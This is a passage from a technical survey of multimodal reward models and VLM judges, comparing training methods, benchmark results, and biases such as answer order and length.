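Larger backbones helped, with diminishing returns. Qwen2.5-VL scored 71.1% on VL-RewardBench at 3B, 79.8% at 7B and 82.8% at 32B. InternVL3 barely improved from 2B (73.8%) to 8B (74.8%). Training on the seven most useful datasets closed the gap between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and both scored 79.9%. Averaging the two models' scores for each response raised the benchmark result to 83.4%, but took twice the compute per judgement. Weighting the models by their accuracy on held-out pairs was no better than the plain average.

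The final BaseReward model uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the two-layer head and was trained on 2.8 million pairs from those seven datasets, using 64 H100 GPUs. It scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench and 72.8% on Multimodal RewardBench. The VL-RewardBench score is 2.3 points above the 79.9% reached with the same backbone and datasets in the averaging experiment, but the researchers searched over learning rates for the final model. Several of the differences between designs are also 2.3 points or less.

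Wang and colleagues' Skywork-VL Reward is also a 7B VLM with a scoring head, but they trained it in several stages, on far less data. When Yang and colleagues ran it on six benchmarks, it averaged 63.0%, against 61.4% for Zang and colleagues' model. The two models also differ in backbone and data, so the gap is only weak evidence that training in stages helps.

### Writing a critique or scoring separate qualities first

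The MM-RLHF project also produced a semi-scalar model, MM-RLHF-Reward, which writes a critique of each answer before its reward head scores it. A good critique gives the head an explicit statement to use, such as that the motorcycle's seat is empty. Scoring is slower because the model has to write a paragraph for every answer. If the critique omits the empty seat or describes a rider who isn't there, the head bases its score on incomplete or false information.

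*BaseReward* trained a plain scalar model and a critique-first model on the same 200,000 pairs, using GPT-4o to write the example critiques. On VL-RewardBench, the scalar model had a macro accuracy of 75.6% and the critique-first model 62.8%. Averaged over the categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the scalar model scored 64.5% and the critique-first model 63.9%, but they were this close only because the critique-first model scored 78.5% on safety and bias, compared with 42.9% for the scalar model.

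The researchers blame the quality of the critiques, because the original MM-RLHF-Reward used human-annotated ones. The evidence for this is mixed. The original scored higher on Multimodal RewardBench, but its macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 51.0%, lower than that of the version that used GPT-4o's critiques. The two versions also had different training data, so neither result isolates the effect of the critiques.

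VL-MDR, from April 2026, makes the score easier to interpret without a written critique. It selects the quality dimensions that matter for a prompt, scores the answer on each, and adds up the weighted scores to get the reward. For the motorcycle question, it might give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and clarity 0.2 (all numbers here are invented). Answer A, which is clear but wrong, gets 0.1 for accuracy and 0.9 for clarity, for a total of 0.26. Answer B gets 0.9 and 0.7, for a total of 0.86. Clarity would presumably get more weight if the prompt asked for a description of the same photo for a child. A developer can see which dimension lowered a score, but not why the model rated the answer as inaccurate. The labels may also be misleading, because a dimension called "detail" may actually measure length.

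### Scoring several answers in one pass

Best-of-N and GRPO both need scores for several answers to one prompt. A scalar reward model normally processes the image again for each of them, which is wasteful when the image or video accounts for most of the input. Yang and colleagues put all the answers into one input instead:

image or video, question, answer 1, separator, answer 2, separator, …, answer N

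The model processes this sequence once. The head then reads the hidden state at the last token of each answer and outputs N scores. The training loss is the cross-entropy over those scores:

loss = −log [exp(s_best) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_N))]

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. If four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0 and 0 and the first is the best, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.61 and the loss is 0.49. The loss ignores how the other three answers are ranked. Training with a loss that used the full ranking did slightly worse, averaging 63.8% over the six benchmarks instead of 64.8%.

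VLMs process their input from left to right, so each answer's hidden state can draw on the answers before it but not on those after it. Shuffling the answers during training discourages order bias, but reordering them can still change their scores.

The main model starts from Molmo2-4B, an open VLM. The researchers froze the vision encoder and trained the language model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training set had 436,000 examples, 35% of them with more than two answers. The model averaged 71.2% across six benchmarks, ahead of every open model they tested and of GPT-5 prompted as a judge (69.5%). But its training data includes RLAIF-V and MM-RLHF, and its two highest scores were on the benchmarks closest to those datasets, VL-RewardBench (82.2%) and MM-RLHF-RewardBench (92.4%).

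In a smaller but fairer test of the method, the researchers trained both kinds of model from the same two VLMs on the same 73,000 examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent. On MR²Bench, the model must choose the best of four answers, so chance is 25%. The other benchmarks use pairs.

| Benchmark | Molmo2-4B, together | Molmo2-4B, separately | Qwen3-VL-4B, together | Qwen3-VL-4B, separately |
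|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VL-RewardBench (macro) | 62.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.8 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 88.8 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| VideoRewardBench (macro) | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
| Average | 64.8 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 63.0 |

With Molmo2-4B, scoring the answers together was more accurate than scoring them separately in every test. With Qwen3-VL-4B, it was less accurate in all three tests that compared pairs of images and more accurate in the other three. Joint scoring is therefore not always more accurate, but it did better with both VLMs when there were four answers to choose from, which is the case it was designed for. The joint model also differed in two ways at once, because it had the other answers as input and its loss used whole groups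 of answers. Applying the same loss to separately computed scores would show how much the model gains from having the other answers as input.

The time saved by scoring answers together depends on how much of the input is visual. On one H100 GPU, scoring two answers together was about 1.9 times as fast as scoring them separately. With four answers, the factor was 3.9 for video but only about 2.0 for images, because the answers make up more of the input with images than with video. On a sample of 30 videos, the time for joint scoring stayed nearly constant from 2 to 16 answers, but accuracy was not tested beyond four answers.

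The comparison also assumes that the video is processed again for each answer when answers are scored separately. Software that reuses the intermediate results for the video and question across answers would close some of the gap.

### Training only a linear head

The frozen-backbone method that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 changes much less of the model. They leave every weight of a Qwen3-VL model as it is and train only a linear head. The head takes the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one layer, averages them, and computes a weighted sum:

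s(x, y) = w · (average hidden state of the answer's tokens)

For the 2B model, w has 2,048 weights, and nothing else changes during training. Once the hidden states are stored, training the head takes about a thousandth of the compute of fine-tuning the whole model. (That leaves out the work of computing the hidden states, which both methods need, and at judging time the whole VLM still has to process every answer.)

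The preference pairs come from image captions collected for PixMo, an open dataset. The original caption is the chosen answer and an altered copy is the rejected one. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Author, style and length stay the same, so the head can't learn from these pairs to score one author or longer text higher. A simple program can make 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

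In the 15,000-pair version of the dataset, only about half the pairs are single edits like this one. Another 15% change all the colours, numbers and positions, 17% replace the end of the caption with the end of another, 10% reorder the sentences and drop some, and 8% use the caption of a different image.

Captions from other images are much easier to produce, but a model can reject them just by checking whether the topic fits. That check can't separate the two fence captions, which both fit a photo of horses. A 2B model fully fine-tuned only on pairs with captions from other images got 99% of similar pairs right, but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the 56.3% of the same VLM with no reward training. An altered caption shares its topic with the original, so the model has to use the detail that was changed. This can work even if some of the originals are incorrect. In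 a simplified model where 90% of the originals are correct, the best score gap between the correct and incorrect versions is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in favour of the correct one.

Training uses groups of eight pairs and compares every original caption in the group with every altered one:

L = (1/64) Σᵢ Σⱼ −log σ(0.1 · (sᵢ⁺ − sⱼ⁻))

Here sᵢ⁺ is the score of original caption i and sⱼ⁻ is the score of altered caption j. Only eight of the 64 comparisons compare a caption with its own altered copy. The other 56 compare captions of different images, so the captions can also differ in length and many other ways.

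#### Which layer to read

A reward head usually takes its input from the VLM's last layer. Li and colleagues got better results using the layer four below the top in the 2B model, six below in the 4B, and twelve below in the 8B and 32B. Perhaps the top layers specialise in predicting the next token and lose information that a simple head could use.

They report a gain of 5.8 points over the last layer for the 4B model, averaged over five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, leaving out safety/bias and visual question answering. They also used that benchmark to choose the layer, which favours the result. On VL-RewardBench, which they didn't use to choose the layer, the gain was 2.1 points. With GLM-4.1V-9B, a VLM from a different family, it was 0.4 points. Reading a lower layer seems worth trying, but 5.8 points is near the top of what to expect.

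#### Results and the length artefact

The next table gives the results in per cent. The "five categories" are the ones just described, averaged with equal weight.

| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Five categories | Safety/bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear head, 2B | 66.9 | 70.8 | 60.2 | 99.8 |
| Linear head, 4B | 68.0 | 72.4 | 63.3 | 95.1 |
| Linear head, 8B | 68.2 | 65.9 | 65.8 | 18.7 |
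| Linear head, 32B | 72.4 | 73.3 | 66.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 65.8 | 72.8 | 66.7 | 74.8 |

At 32B, the head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points more than GPT-4o. The lead comes entirely from the hallucination pairs, which make up 749 of the 1,247. The head scored 81.0% on these, against the 67.6% that Zang and colleagues list for GPT-4o. It trailed GPT-4o on general questions (47.5% to 49.1%) and on reasoning (66.3% to 70.5%). One would expect this pattern from a head trained only on captions with altered details.

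GPT-4o is also an old baseline for a method from October 2026. On a newer benchmark, MMRB2, the same 32B VLM beat the linear head by 4.7 points when prompted to write its own judgements. This takes far more compute, because the model has to write out two judgements for each comparison, one for each order of the answers.

Caption edits also work better than ordinary preference data for training this small head. With 15,000 pairs each, heads on the 2B model scored between 67.9% and 70.9% on VL-RewardBench when trained on edits, and 66.0% when trained on RLAIF-V. The edited captions are longer, though, so the heads trained on them were given more than twice as much text. On the five categories, fine-tuning the whole 2B model on the RLAIF-V pairs gave 61.3%, against about 58% for the heads trained on edits. Training only a head takes less compute than fine-tuning the whole model, but it does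 worse on some kinds of question.

The same recipe gives 99.8% on safety/bias with the 2B model and 18.7% with the 8B model because the two heads react to answer length in opposite ways, so the column shows little about safety. In a shorter version of the experiment, Li and colleagues trained heads from eight random starts at each size. The correlation between score and answer length was −0.57 at 2B and +0.44 at 8B, so the smaller model's heads tended to give short answers higher scores, while the larger model's heads tended to give long answers higher scores. Accuracy on safety/bias averaged 96.7% at 2B and 56.9% at 8B, a smaller gap than between the two main heads but far too large to be chance.

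The scoring head can learn a preference for caption length, and whether it prefers longer or shorter captions depends on the underlying VLM. Single-word edits were meant to prevent this, but cutting or replacing parts of a caption usually shortens it, and altered captions are about 5% shorter on average. The 56 comparisons between different images don't control for length at all.

The artefact is large enough to change which model looks best. The 2B head beats the 8B head by 4.9 points over all of Multimodal RewardBench but loses by 5.6 points on the five categories.

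## Training a model that writes its judgement

Unlike a scalar reward model, a generative judge can work before any training, given a suitable prompt. In VideoRewardBench, Zhang and colleagues used a typical prompt for the general-purpose models. They told each model to compare two answers on points such as accuracy, helpfulness and level of detail, give a short explanation, and end with a fixed code for the better answer. They also told it to ignore the order and length of the answers.

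Small VLMs judge poorly unless they are trained to do it. *MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 29.6% on VL-RewardBench for the open VLM LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The model got 57.1% of the reasoning pairs right but only 20.1% of the hallucination pairs. It therefore chose the hallucinated answer more often than the accurate one, unless about 60% or more of its verdicts on those pairs were ties or missing.

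### Learning from written critiques

LLaVA-Critic, from October 2024, starts from the same VLM and adds supervised training on judgements. Each training example contains an image, a question, one or two answers, and GPT-4o's score or ranking with its reasons. The model learns to reproduce the judgement token by token, and it can score a single answer (pointwise) or compare two (pairwise).

When the VL-RewardBench team tested this training, the pointwise version gained 14.7 points over the untrained 7B model and the pairwise version gained 9.2. A pointwise judge can score a single answer. Pairwise judging needs two, but it can go straight to the detail on which similar answers differ, which may matter more when both would get the same score.

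The gains are uneven across the benchmark. In Pi and colleagues' table, LLaVA-Critic-7B scores 47.7% on general questions (up from 32.2%), 45.5% on hallucination (up from 20.1%) and 58.7% on reasoning (up from 57.1%). Its overall score of 49.6% is 20 points above its base model's but no better than guessing. Imitating GPT-4o's critiques evidently helped the model check descriptions but did very little to help it judge arguments.

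But published scores for the same judge can differ a lot. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) put LLaVA-Critic at 41.2% overall. Pi and colleagues also warn that an outdated version of the scoring script mixed up some general and hallucination pairs. Zang and colleagues used that version, so their scalar model's 84.7% on general questions, and its large lead over GPT-4o on them, may be partly due to this error. Scores are therefore safer to compare within one paper than between papers.

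### One step of reinforcement learning

Supervised training needs a written critique for every example, and the judge learns the teacher's mistakes along with its method. Reinforcement learning needs only a label marking the better answer.

In the motorcycle question, the label favours answer B (nobody is riding). The judge writes eight judgements of the pair, at a temperature high enough for them to differ. Six pick B and two pick A. A program reads the verdicts and gives one point for the correct format and one for the correct choice, so the six correct judgements get 2 points each and the two wrong ones get 1. Under GRPO, the advantage is about +0.58 for each correct judgement and −1.73 for each wrong one. The update makes every token of the correct judgements more likely, including the reasoning, and every token of the wrong ones less likely.

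If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the pair has no effect on training. Developers therefore look for pairs that the judge sometimes gets wrong.

The weakness is that the reward depends only on the verdict. One of the six judgements may correctly identify the empty seat, while another may favour B because it is longer or because of a mistaken claim that it correctly describes a man on the motorcycle, but both get the same credit.

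### R1-Reward

R1-Reward starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zhang and colleagues collected about 200,000 pairs, roughly half from the human-labelled MM-RLHF and the rest from RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and WildVision-Battle. GPT-4o wrote a judgement for each pair, with up to three attempts to match the label. The model first learned from these judgements, a stage developers call a cold start. Reinforcement learning then used only the pairs on which GPT-4o's first attempt did not match the label. These are the hard pairs, but they presumably also include many of the mislabelled ones.

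The researchers began with Reinforce++, an algorithm that compares each reward with the batch average. Training collapsed at around step 150, and the model produced garbled text up to the length limit. They traced the collapse to two numerical problems.

The first is a gap in PPO's clipping, which Reinforce++ inherits. Each update multiplies a token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and PPO clips this ratio to keep it near 1. But when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large, the loss uses the unclipped ratio. If a token's log-probability has risen from −10 to −0.1, the ratio is almost 20,000, and that token dominates the update. R1-Reward limits the ratio to between 1/1,000 and 1,000 before the rest of the calculation, so tokens outside that range contribute no gradient.

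The other problem appears once the judge is usually right. In a batch with 255 correct verdicts and one wrong one, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the wrong verdict an advantage of about −16. R1-Reward keeps the update small by setting any advantage beyond three standard deviations to zero. But if rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this filter discards every wrong verdict whenever fewer than 10% of the batch are wrong, so the judge no longer learns directly from those mistakes.

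Zhang and colleagues also saw judgements that argued for one answer and then picked the other. Since only the verdict counted, a lucky verdict after a contradictory argument earned full reward, and training reinforced the contradiction. They added a referee, an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which checks whether the verdict follows from the reasoning. The reward became

reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

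where each term is 1 or 0. A correct, consistent and properly formatted judgement earns 2.0. If the reasoning contradicts the correct verdict, it earns 1.5. A wrong verdict earns at most 0.5, whether or not the reasoning supports it, so the judge can't profit from being consistently wrong.

The referee checks whether the reasoning agrees with the verdict, but not whether the reasoning matches the image. A judgement that picks B because of a nonexistent flaw in answer A still earns 2.0. Zhang and colleagues report severe hallucination and unstable results when training without this reward, but they give no accuracy figure for that run.

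### UnifiedReward-Think and MR. Judge

UnifiedReward-Think starts from UnifiedReward, which was already a judge but gave direct verdicts or short justifications. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained it to reason at length in three stages:

1. For the cold start, GPT-4o wrote judgements of about 5,000 pairs of generated images. The researchers kept only those with the right verdict and trained the model to reproduce them.
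2. The model then judged a much larger mixture of pairs, which covered both generated images and videos and answers to questions about them. It trained on its own judgements wherever the verdict was right. This is called rejection sampling.
3. The pairs it had judged wrongly went into GRPO, with eight judgements per pair.

The cold start taught the model the format of a long judgement, using pairs quite unlike those in VL-RewardBench. It lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 67.5% to 66.9%.

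Wang and colleagues use no referee. Their judge scores each answer on several qualities and adds up the scores, and they argue that a correct verdict therefore validates the reasoning behind it. This is too optimistic, because the scores can add up to the right verdict even if several of them rest on things that aren't in the image.

MR. Judge turns judging into a multiple-choice question with two to four answers, labelled A to D. Pi and colleagues took questions with good answers from public training sets and had a VLM write versions of those answers damaged by a hallucination, an omission, faulty reasoning or a false fact. The original only has to be better than its damaged copies. With up to four options, the judge can choose among several samples in one pass.

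A text-only model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote the examples of long reasoning. It received a description of the image and a hint about the right answer, then wrote an argument as if it had reached that answer by itself. A language model then removed mentions of the hint and changed "the image description" to "the image". These examples teach the judge the form of a long comparison, but they are justifications of a known answer, written without access to the image.

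Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for choosing the right letter (90% of the reward) and using the right format (10%). At first the format reward stalled or fell because the judge repeated itself or never finished. Pi and colleagues fixed this by giving no reward to any judgement over a length limit of 1,024.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

The table gives overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench in per cent. For UnifiedReward-Think, supervised training includes the rejection-sampling stage.

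| Judge | Starting model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Reward (7B) | not reported | 64.8 | 71.9 | 7.1 |
| UnifiedReward-Think (7B) | 67.5 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 1.7 |
| MR. Judge (3B) | not reported | 69.4 | 72.2 | 2.8 |
| MR. Judge (7B) | not reported | 70.3 | 75.5 | 5.2 |

Of the models here, only UnifiedReward-Think has a published score for its starting point. It gained 6.3 points in total, mostly from training on its own correct judgements before GRPO. Applying GRPO directly to UnifiedReward, without written reasoning or the other two stages, gave a score of 69.0%.

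Reinforcement learning helped MR. Judge even without the borrowed reasoning. The 7B model reached 72.7% with reinforcement learning alone, more than with supervised training alone. Combining the two added another 2.8 points.

R1-Reward's stability fixes also affected accuracy. Without the advantage filter it scored 69.0%, and without the early limit on the ratio 67.4%.

Its 7.1-point gain should be treated with some caution. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on hallucination pairs, compared with four to five points on the other two kinds. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* that VL-RewardBench overlaps with POVID as well as RLAIF-V, and R1-Reward was trained on both. The supervised version used the same pairs, but reinforcement learning trained on the hard ones five more times.

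Chen and colleagues also tested these judges on their own benchmark, M-JudgeBench. R1-Reward scored 44.5%, compared with 39.6% for untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Even that 4.9-point gain isn't purely from training, because R1-Reward could reason before its verdict while the base model had to answer directly. A Qwen-based UnifiedReward-Think scored 46.9%, slightly below the 48.0% of UnifiedReward. (All these scores are low because about a quarter of the pairs set a bare correct answer against a detailed wrong solution, and almost every model prefers the detailed one.)

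These results also do not show that writing a judgement works better than giving a score, because the scalar baseline in the R1-Reward comparison was probably weak. With the same 200,000 pairs and the same VLM, Zhang and colleagues' own scalar model reached only 56.4% on VL-RewardBench, and their critique-first model reached 60.8%. But the scalar model that *BaseReward* trained on 200,000 pairs reached a macro accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 71.4% for R1-Reward.

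### Order bias

A pairwise judge that always picks the first answer gets 50% if the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, and its verdicts contain no information. Milder order bias is harder to see in an accuracy score, but running the judge on each pair in both orders reveals it. Order bias also makes best-of-N unreliable, because the winner of a series of comparisons depends on the order of the candidates.

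The usual precaution is to balance the training data. R1-Reward's training set puts the better answer first in half the pairs, and MR. Judge shuffles both the answers and their letters. Pi and colleagues call this shuffling essential but publish no comparison without it.

Balanced labels don't always prevent a judge from favouring one answer position. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge of the same name from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a VLM that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The labels were split evenly between A and B, but during training the judge chose A about twice as often as B. With evenly split labels, a judge that favours A two to one must get at least one pair in six wrong, however well it interprets the images.

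MJ1 writes its judgement in a fixed sequence, a format that gives a small gain even without training. It describes the images, lists the claims in each answer, checks those claims against its descriptions, compares the answers on set criteria, and gives each a score from 1 to 10, with no ties. The researchers use this structure to reward consistency under swapped order:

1. The judge writes 32 judgements of a pair.
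2. A program copies each judgement and swaps the two answers in the input. It also swaps the labels A and B in the copied descriptions, claims and checks.
3. The program deletes the comparison and scores from the copy, and the judge writes them again at temperature 0.
4. If the preference moves from one label to the other, the judge has kept to the same answer, and the judgement earns one extra point. If the judge sticks with the same label, it earns nothing extra.

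A correct verdict also earns one point, and correct formatting earns up to 0.2. The program calculates advantages over a group of 64 that includes both the originals and the copies.

After the researchers added this reward, the judge chose A and B about equally often. That is good evidence against a general preference for A, but equal totals don't prove that the judge would prefer the same answer in each pair if the order were swapped. The check also covers only the final verdict, so a model could pass it while still describing whichever answer comes first more generously.

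Adding the consistency reward instead of multiplying it has a further drawback. As the paper describes it, a judge that picks the wrong answer in both orders gets the same reward as one that picks the right answer in the original order and switches to the other answer after the swap. R1-Reward's formula avoids this by rewarding consistency only when the verdict is correct.

MJ1 scored 77.0% on MMRB2, compared with 58.5% for its base model and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger Google model. Three of the four parts of MMRB2 involve judging generated or edited images. On the fourth, which tests reasoning about images, the score rose from the base model's 57.3% to 76.4%. Supervised training, the reward for correct verdicts and the consistency reward all contributed to these scores. Kumar and colleagues report no accuracy for a version without the consistency reward, so its share of the 18.5-point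 overall gain is unknown.

They offer some evidence that consistency is related to using the image. When they gave the untrained base model images from other examples, its consistency and accuracy both fell. Blank images also lowered both, though consistency fell less. They acknowledge that a judge could still learn to write consistent text that ignores the image.

### Building pairs by tree search

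Shuffling removes the link between position and quality, but length can still give the label away. Chen and colleagues' method, Judge-MCTS, produces pairs in which it can't. (MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search, a way of exploring many sequences of choices while spending most effort on promising ones.)

The search begins with an image, a question and a known answer. Each branch of the tree adds one reasoning step, such as identifying an object or applying a formula. Qwen2.5-VL-7B continues the solution from different points, and an estimate of how likely each path is to be correct guides the search. Judge-MCTS keeps the bad paths too, whereas a normal solver would keep only the best one. It sorts the finished solutions into four groups by length (short or long) and correctness.

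Every kind of correct solution is then paired with every kind of wrong one. In two of the four combinations the solutions are similar in length, in one the correct solution is longer, and in one it is shorter. With equal numbers of each combination, a judge gains no advantage by preferring long answers. The wrong solutions are real attempts by a VLM, unlike those in MR. Judge, which contain planted errors.

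Ordinary preference data can make length bias worse. M-JudgeBench includes a set of pairs whose answers differ greatly in length. LLaVA-v1.6, an older VLM, got 40.9% of these right before training and 23.2% after supervised training on 142,000 pairs from public datasets. Adding 13,000 tree-search pairs to that training raised its accuracy to 46.0%.

Across six base models, adding the tree-search pairs to supervised training raised overall accuracy on M-JudgeBench by 4.0 to 12.4 points. On VL-RewardBench, the change ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.6. The team that made the training pairs also built M-JudgeBench, and both use the same contrasts of length and correctness. The added pairs are still useful if the goal is to reduce length bias, but they don't improve judging in general.

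Qwen3-VL-8B started at 63.9% on VL-RewardBench and reached 77.2% after supervised training on the public pairs. Reinforcement learning on a roughly equal mixture of tree-search and public pairs raised that score to 80.8% and its score on the length pairs from 26.2% to 44.5%. Chen and colleagues don't report reinforcement learning on public pairs alone, so some of these gains may come from reinforcement learning itself rather than the tree-search pairs.

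In these tests the model gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It still scored higher on VL-RewardBench than R1-Reward or MR. Judge, which both reason first. Its newer base model may account for much of the difference, but a high score does not require long written reasoning.

### The failure on video

R1-Reward was trained on images, so its score on VideoRewardBench shows how well its judgement carries over to video. R1-Reward scored 39.0%, while its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 54.6% without the reward training. Flex-Judge, which starts from the same base model and was trained to reason about judgements using only text, scored 34.6%.

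Training without video doesn't always do this. Skywork-VL Reward, a scalar model built on the same VLM, scored 60.5%. LLaVA-Critic-7B, trained on images, scored 57.1%, 1.9 points above its base. UnifiedReward-Think, which was trained on video, scored 54.4%, slightly below UnifiedReward's 56.6%. The evidence that reinforcement learning itself harms transfer therefore comes mostly from R1-Reward.

On 1,563 pairs, R1-Reward's score of 39.0% is too far below chance to be bad luck. Either it systematically preferred the worse answer, or many of its outputs contained no usable verdict. Zhang and colleagues used a program to extract each verdict. Where that failed, another model classified the output as a preference for A, a preference for B, a tie or unknown. They don't say how many outputs were classified as ties or unknown, so it's unclear which explanation is right. If R1-Reward's usable verdicts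 were right half the time, 22% of its outputs would have to lack one to produce its score. For Flex-Judge, the figure is 31%.

Several details suggest that missing verdicts are part of the explanation. Both judges scored below 50% in all five categories, and Flex-Judge's scores stayed between 30% and 37% on very different kinds of question. R1-Reward improved by 14.3 points when nine of its judgements were combined by voting, which is hard to explain if it reliably preferred the worse answer. MR. Judge's early training also showed that a judge can learn to reason without reaching a verdict.

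The choice of test questions may explain some of the rest. For short questions, knowledge and reasoning, the benchmark's developers removed questions that Qwen2-VL-7B, a predecessor of R1-Reward's base, could answer. Related models may tend to give the same wrong answers. But the developers didn't filter long descriptions this way, and there R1-Reward scored 36.0% and its base 56.2%.

The benchmark's developers would need to publish the number of missing verdicts and the accuracy on the remaining pairs to settle this. The difference matters because software can detect a missing verdict and retry or use another judge, but it will pass a wrong verdict into the training data.

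## Scoring each step of a visual reasoning chain

The reward models described so far judge an answer as a whole, which can hide where it goes wrong. Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ViLBench*, show two solutions by OpenAI's o1 to a question about the perimeter of a parallelogram. The diagram has lengths of 10 m and 12 m and an angle of 60°. One solution, slightly condensed, goes like this:

1. The base is 10 m, the height is 12 m, and the sides meet at 60°.
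2. The slanted side is therefore 12 / sin 60° ≈ 13.86 m.
3. The perimeter is 2 × (10 + 13.86) ≈ 47.7 m.

Step 1 misreads the diagram. The 12 m is the length of a side, so the perimeter is 44 m. The algebra after step 1 is valid.

A low score for the whole solution is enough to rank it below the other one. It is too coarse for training, because GRPO would penalise the correct trigonometry along with the misreading. It also comes too late to let a developer abandon a bad attempt early. Scoring each step adds little for short answers, like the ones about the motorcycle.

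### Labelling steps by continuing the solution

A process reward model needs a label for every step. For *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had people label 26,950 steps for a test set, which took 39 person-days. At that rate, the two million steps in their training set would have taken about 2,900 person-days to label.

The training set was labelled automatically. A VLM continues each solution 16 times from the end of each step, and a program compares the final answers with the known correct answer. Each step's estimated correctness is the share of its continuations that reach that answer.

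Suppose that 12 of 16 continuations are correct after step 1 of the parallelogram solution and 3 of 16 after step 2, giving estimates of 0.75 and 0.19. The first is high because the model still has access to the diagram and often corrects its misreading by identifying 12 m as a side. After step 2, it has a calculation to build on and rarely corrects the earlier error. The misreading in step 1 therefore scores higher than the valid algebra in step 2.

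The estimate measures how likely this particular model is to finish correctly from this point. It can therefore be high after a wrong step if the model recovers or guesses well, and low after a sound step if the question is too hard for the model. One question in the dataset asks for the date in a letter. After an opening sentence that only announces the task, 1 of 16 continuations is correct, compared with 9 after the step that interprets "11/20" as 20 November. The final answer, "11/20", is marked wrong, perhaps because the answer key uses another format.

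VisualPRM's training labels are lenient because a step counts as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. Both steps above would pass. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model guessing at random would fail on all 16 continuations only 1% of the time, so almost any step would pass. Only about 10% of the steps in the dataset are labeled wrong.

Stricter rules did worse, however. Requiring an estimate above 0.25 lowered the model's score for detecting wrong steps from 62.0 to 60.2 and its accuracy when choosing among eight solutions from 41.1% to 40.0%. A stricter rule probably rejects too many sound steps on hard questions.

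They also tried labelling each step by whether it raised or lowered the estimate. This lowered the two results to 55.0% and 37.4%, although it sounds better suited to finding the step at fault. With 16 continuations, two equally good steps can easily differ by two or three successes by chance, so many of these labels are noise.

### Judges, tree search and visual programs

A stronger model can also judge the steps directly. In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write solutions that first describe the image and then reason about it. OpenAI's o4-mini then marked each step as correct or incorrect. If such a judge reads the diagram correctly, it can reject the misread height even if later continuations would recover from it.

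About 86% of the errors it found were in the descriptions. This overstates how often perception is the problem in general, because more than two thirds of the solutions are for RAVEN, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The researchers also discarded everything after the first error, so a misreading at the start hides any later mistakes in reasoning.

Tu and colleagues used tree search, as Judge-MCTS does, to produce ViLReward-73K, with 73,560 scored steps from about 17,000 questions. Simulations estimate how far each path is from a correct answer, and GPT-4o judges the final answers. Each partial solution gets a value between 0 and 1, which rises with good steps and falls with bad ones. Tu and colleagues trained ViLPRM, a 3B scalar model, to predict these values. The values carry more information than yes-or-no labels, but they mix correctness with progress, so a sound first step can have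 a low value because most of the work remains.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, replaced the written solution with code. In their method, SVIP, GPT-4o mini writes a Python program one block at a time. To answer whether a photo has more red cars than blue ones, the first block might find the cars, the second sort them by colour, and the third compare the counts. Running the program yields three labels for each block:

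- Relevance: the block runs without an error.
- Logic: it passes tests of its logical operations and of the format of its results.
- Attribute: other models agree with what its vision tools report, such as the colour of a car.

A VLM then rewrites each block and its results as a reasoning step in plain language, and each step keeps its block's labels. If the third block wrongly picks the smaller count, the logic label marks the error, even if the cars and colours are right.

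The labels were 83% similar to human ones. A 7B model trained on them predicted relevance correctly 92.3% of the time, but logic only 61.0% and attributes 58.9%. The relevance score raises the average to 70.7%, but it measures how well the model predicts whether code ran, which is of little use for judging an ordinary solution. Keeping the labels separate still seems to help, since merging them into one lowered the model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 68.0% to 55.2%.

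### Combining the step scores

To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. The table uses invented scores to compare the solution that misreads the parallelogram with a correct one that was scored less confidently.

| Rule | Misread solution (0.30, 0.95, 0.95) | Correct solution (0.75, 0.70, 0.70) | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | Correct |
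| Product | 0.27 | 0.37 | Correct |
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.72 | Misread |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.70 | Misread |

Scoring the whole chain by its minimum step score suits chains in which any error invalidates the result, but one mistakenly low step score can give a good solution a low overall score. The product of the step scores also suits such chains, but it penalises length, since three steps scored at 0.9 give 0.73 and ten give 0.35. The mean smooths out noise in the step scores but can hide a fatal error. The last step's score works only if a suspected error in step 1 still lowers it.

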